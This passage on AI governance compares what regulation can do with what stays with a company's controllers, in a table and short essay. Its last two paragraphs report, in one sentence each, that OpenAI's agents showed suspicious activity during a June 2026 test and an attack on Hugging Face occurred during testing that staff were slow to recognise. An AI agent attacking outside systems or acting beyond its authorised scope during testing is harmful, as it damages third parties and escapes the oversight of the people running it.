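A regulator could do some of the work people hope a trust or a careful founder will do, and could do it at least as well. The table separates this work from decisions that would stay inside the company under any law governments now seem likely to pass.

| Function | What law can do | What stays with whoever controls the company |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and disclosure | Set minimum tests and require honest reports | Whether to look for dangers the tests miss |
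| Keeping safety promises | Require audits and punish violations | What to promise, above the legal minimum |
| Stopping a release | Let a regulator block or withdraw a model | Every release the regulator does not examine in time |
| Internal use | Require reports and inspections | Who gets access, and when to stop a test |
| Pace of development | License or limit large training runs, which none of these laws does | How fast to train, and how much to spend on safety |
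| Paying for harm | Make the company compensate victims, up to what it is worth | Whether to risk harm greater than that |
| Appointments | Require independent committees and protect employees who report dangers | Whom to hire, promote and dismiss |

Law is better suited than corporate form to setting minimum standards, because it binds every developer. A trust can make Anthropic more careful, but it cannot stop a less careful competitor from releasing a similar model. A legal minimum applies to both, so a company that would have been careful anyway is at less of a competitive disadvantage.

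Whoever controls the company still has to make decisions that are urgent or unexpected. In late June 2026, OpenAI's staff had to decide whether to stop a test because of suspicious activity by the company's agents. No rule specifically addressed that situation, and a regulator relying on quarterly summaries would have learned of it weeks too late. Someone inside the company had to recognize the danger and be willing to accept a delay.

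A licensing system like the FDA's would take the decision to release a model away from the company. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, before OpenAI had a product to submit for approval. A regulator could cover part of that period by licensing the most dangerous tests, much as the FDA reviews plans for human drug trials before they begin. It would need inspectors who understood OpenAI's test systems at least as well as OpenAI's own staff, who misread the first signs of trouble.
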